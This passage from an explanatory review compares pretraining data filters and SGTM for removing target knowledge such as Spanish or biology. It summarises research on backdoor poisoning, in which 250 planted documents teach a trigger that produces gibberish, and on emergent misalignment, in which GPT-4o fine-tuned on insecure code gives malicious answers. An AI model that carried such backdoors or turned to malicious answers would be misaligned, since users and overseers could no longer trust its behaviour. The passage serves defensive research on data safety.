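2. Text labelled as Spanish may change only the reserved part.
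3. For a sample of text confidently labelled as English, the reserved part is switched off, so that the model learns to manage without it.
4. All other text, including the missed Spanish, trains the whole network in the normal way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

The filtered model quickly got better at predicting Spanish once even a few Spanish stories got through, while the SGTM model improved much more slowly. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, went unrecognised, the SGTM model predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Even without a label, the missed text mostly changed the reserved part of the model, apparently because that part had already specialised in Spanish.

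SGTM made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish missed, the model trained with SGTM finished about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues also tested a grid of true-positive rates (recall) and false-positive rates. SGTM suppressed Spanish better than filtering at most points on the grid, and filtering matched it only at perfect recall. SGTM's disadvantage in English was greatest when the classifier was good, which is when a developer needs SGTM least. The grid shows differences between the two methods, so a developer can't use it to work out how much Spanish a filtered model learns at, say, 98% recall.

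It also doesn't hold compute constant. Each model made one pass through its data, so a filter with more false positives left the model with less text and less training. Any decline in English performance could come from the smaller amount of text or the shorter training.

The target was also extremely common. The reported figures imply about 720 million Spanish tokens, or 60% of the corpus. A filter that misses 1% of them leaves 7.2 million, about 1.5% of the filtered corpus. In many real corpora, the entire target class would make up a smaller share than that before any filtering.

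### False positives when compute is fixed

Shilov and colleagues did fix compute in a second test, where they tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles whose main subject was biology. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so other articles took the place of the removed ones.

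The table converts each model's loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model would have needed only 5% of the compute to predict that kind of text equally well, a 20-fold slowdown. A negative penalty is an improvement.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
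| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter's extra removals raised the slowdown in biology only from about 20 to 25, but they did enormous damage in the neighbouring fields. Other subjects improved, because the model spent more of its training on them. A developer who looked only at an average over all subjects could easily miss the damage. (SGTM's 99% is a rougher figure than the others, since it implies an unfiltered model smaller than any that the researchers trained.)

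The weak filter missed biology inside articles on other subjects, which is a more realistic kind of error than the misses in the bilingual test. These misses made little difference to retraining. The model with the weak filter needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the model with the strict filter needed 92 million. That comparison favours the weak filter, though both models were far too small for a test of hazardous knowledge.

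### When the misses cluster

The bilingual test and the reversed token labels both spread misses throughout the target class, whereas real filters tend to miss documents that have something in common, such as everyday vocabulary or an unfamiliar language. This clustering of misses matters a lot for technical knowledge, where one paper seldom substitutes for another, but less for Spanish stories, since a model can learn the same basic grammar from almost any of them.

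In the running example, suppose the 400,000 target documents cover 50 subtopics with 8,000 documents each. Two filters each have 98% recall. The first misses 2% of each subtopic, or 160 documents. The second catches every document on 49 subtopics and misses all 8,000 on the other one. Suppose a model learns a subtopic once it has trained on a certain number of documents about it.

| Documents needed to learn a subtopic | Subtopics learned, scattered misses | Subtopics learned, clustered misses |
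|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Which filter is safer depends on how many documents the model needs to learn from. If it needs 1,000, the scattered misses are harmless, but the clustered ones leave a whole subtopic intact. If a more efficient model needs only 100, the filter with scattered misses has achieved almost nothing.

Real models learn more gradually, and individual facts matter too. If a fact appears in 50 of the target documents, the first filter has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of removing every copy and leaves one copy on average. The second filter leaves either no copies or all 50.

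A benchmark could also fail to detect the clustered misses. Suppose it has 868 questions spread evenly over the subtopics, and an unfiltered model scores 43% where guessing would score 25%. A model that had learned only the missed subtopic would score about 25.4% overall. Its score on the 17 questions covering that subtopic would have a standard error of more than 10 points. If the test documents came from the same sources as the classifier's training documents, they might not include the subtopic, and the filter's measured recall would then be 100%.

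*DETER* leaves open how missed subdomains affect the model. The question matters because of how the method works. The researchers filter the corpus and then, at intervals during pretraining, train the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This step doesn't include missed documents, so it limits what the model learns from them only if the suppression spreads from other documents. A false positive can harm the model twice, because the filter removes the text and the later training can make the model worse at predicting it.

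A developer can test the effect of clustered misses by training two models on filtered data. For the first, they put back all the removed target documents on one subtopic, or all those in one format or language. For the second, they put back randomly chosen target documents with the same total number of tokens. The target evaluation needs perhaps 100 questions on the chosen subtopic to bring the standard error down to four or five percentage points.

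### Number or share

The best evidence that a tiny number of documents can affect a large model comes from deliberate poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted training documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few.

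The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If an attacker planted 12,500 such documents, a filter with 98% recall would still miss 250. By the rule of three, ruling out that many in a corpus of 400 million documents would require checking a random sample of about 4.8 million and finding none.

The result with 250 poisoned documents does not establish how many missed virology papers a model can learn from, because every poisoned document taught the same simple association, while 250 papers might contain thousands of different facts. The trigger also appeared nowhere in the clean text, so that text probably did little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

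Image models gave the opposite result. *No Safe Dose* added the same 96,000 unsafe images to a collection of 8 million and a collection of 1 million, then trained a model on each for the same number of steps. On mostly adversarial prompts, the model trained on the larger collection produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the other. When both collections had the same share of unsafe images (1.2%), the results were close, even though the larger collection had eight times as many unsafe images. Doubling the training length at a fixed share also made almost no difference.

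These findings can both be true, because a backdoor is a single association that a model either learns or doesn't, whereas the rate of unsafe images reflects a general tendency that safe images can dilute. The effect also depended on what the unsafe images showed. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that unsafe training images added to the rate of unsafe images in the model's output.

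For factual knowledge, the effect of the share may be more abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall the details. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it could still recall almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

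Their explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and reduces its overall error most by using that capacity for common patterns. Rare facts become worth storing only when the model is large enough or the facts appear often enough. Using fewer biographies, each repeated more often, helped the models remember more of them. Missed documents that repeat the same facts may therefore be easier to learn from than an equal number of unrelated ones.

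Typical filter misses make up far less than 10% of a corpus, which was the lowest share in these main experiments, so the thresholds don't apply to them. The warning about pilots probably still applies, since a small model may learn nothing from the misses while a larger one trained on the same corpus learns a great deal.

That would fit Shilov and colleagues' view that larger models need more accurate filters. It would also be consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering slows larger models more, because they measure the slowdown by comparing filtered models with unfiltered ones. A large filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart than a small one does and still have learned more than the small one.

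Retraining filtered models on the target text gives another estimate of how much is enough, but the results vary widely. *DETER*'s filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues' much smaller Wikipedia model needed 85 million tokens of biology. The difference may be partly because *DETER*'s models had trained on educational web pages and could improve their predictions quickly just by picking up the style of a medical paper. A developer who wants to know how many missed documents are tolerable should therefore test for the dangerous knowledge itself rather than rely on loss alone.

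### Influence without target content

A careful labeller could recognise the harmful documents discussed so far, but some harmful influence comes from text with no visible connection to the harm. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, build on the discovery that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies that produced the effect with harmless or unrelated training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

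All this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a small dataset has a concentrated effect, so it doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in pretraining. But it shows a limit of recall as a measure of a filter. Suppose a filter's target class is text that encourages violence. A labeller will correctly mark a file of insecure code as non-target, and the filter will correctly keep it. If training on such files makes the model encourage violence, a filter with 100% recall can still fail to prevent that behaviour.

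Better labelling can't fix this, because the labels already identify the subject correctly, and something other than the subject may matter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that traced features associated with emergent misalignment back to pretraining documents. In that work, a question-and-answer structure or phrasing typical of language models seemed to matter.

Data attribution tries to measure influence directly. A simple version uses the earlier formula to calculate each document's alignment with the target test for a single training step. The alignment is calculated from two gradients, one for the document and one for the target test. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase its error on some text fastest. The two gradients are multiplied entry by entry, and the results are added up. If the total is positive, training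 on the document makes the model better at the target test, whatever the document is about. *Follow the Gradient* applies this to emergent misalignment by comparing the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of the harmful answers that the models later gave.

Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by attribution instead of by topic. Computing a document's gradient takes about as much compute as training on it, so a developer would probably score a sample and train a small classifier on the scores. The scores change as the model learns, and a simple version of attribution covers only one training step of a very long run. A developer must also choose the target test in advance, so attribution can find unexpected causes of a known harm but not a harm nobody thought to test for.

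Attribution scores also need validation. A developer can replace the highest-scoring documents that the topic filter kept with ordinary text, then train a model on the result. If the model's target ability falls further than it does after removing the same amount of kept text at random, the scores can be used to identify influential documents that the topic labels missed.
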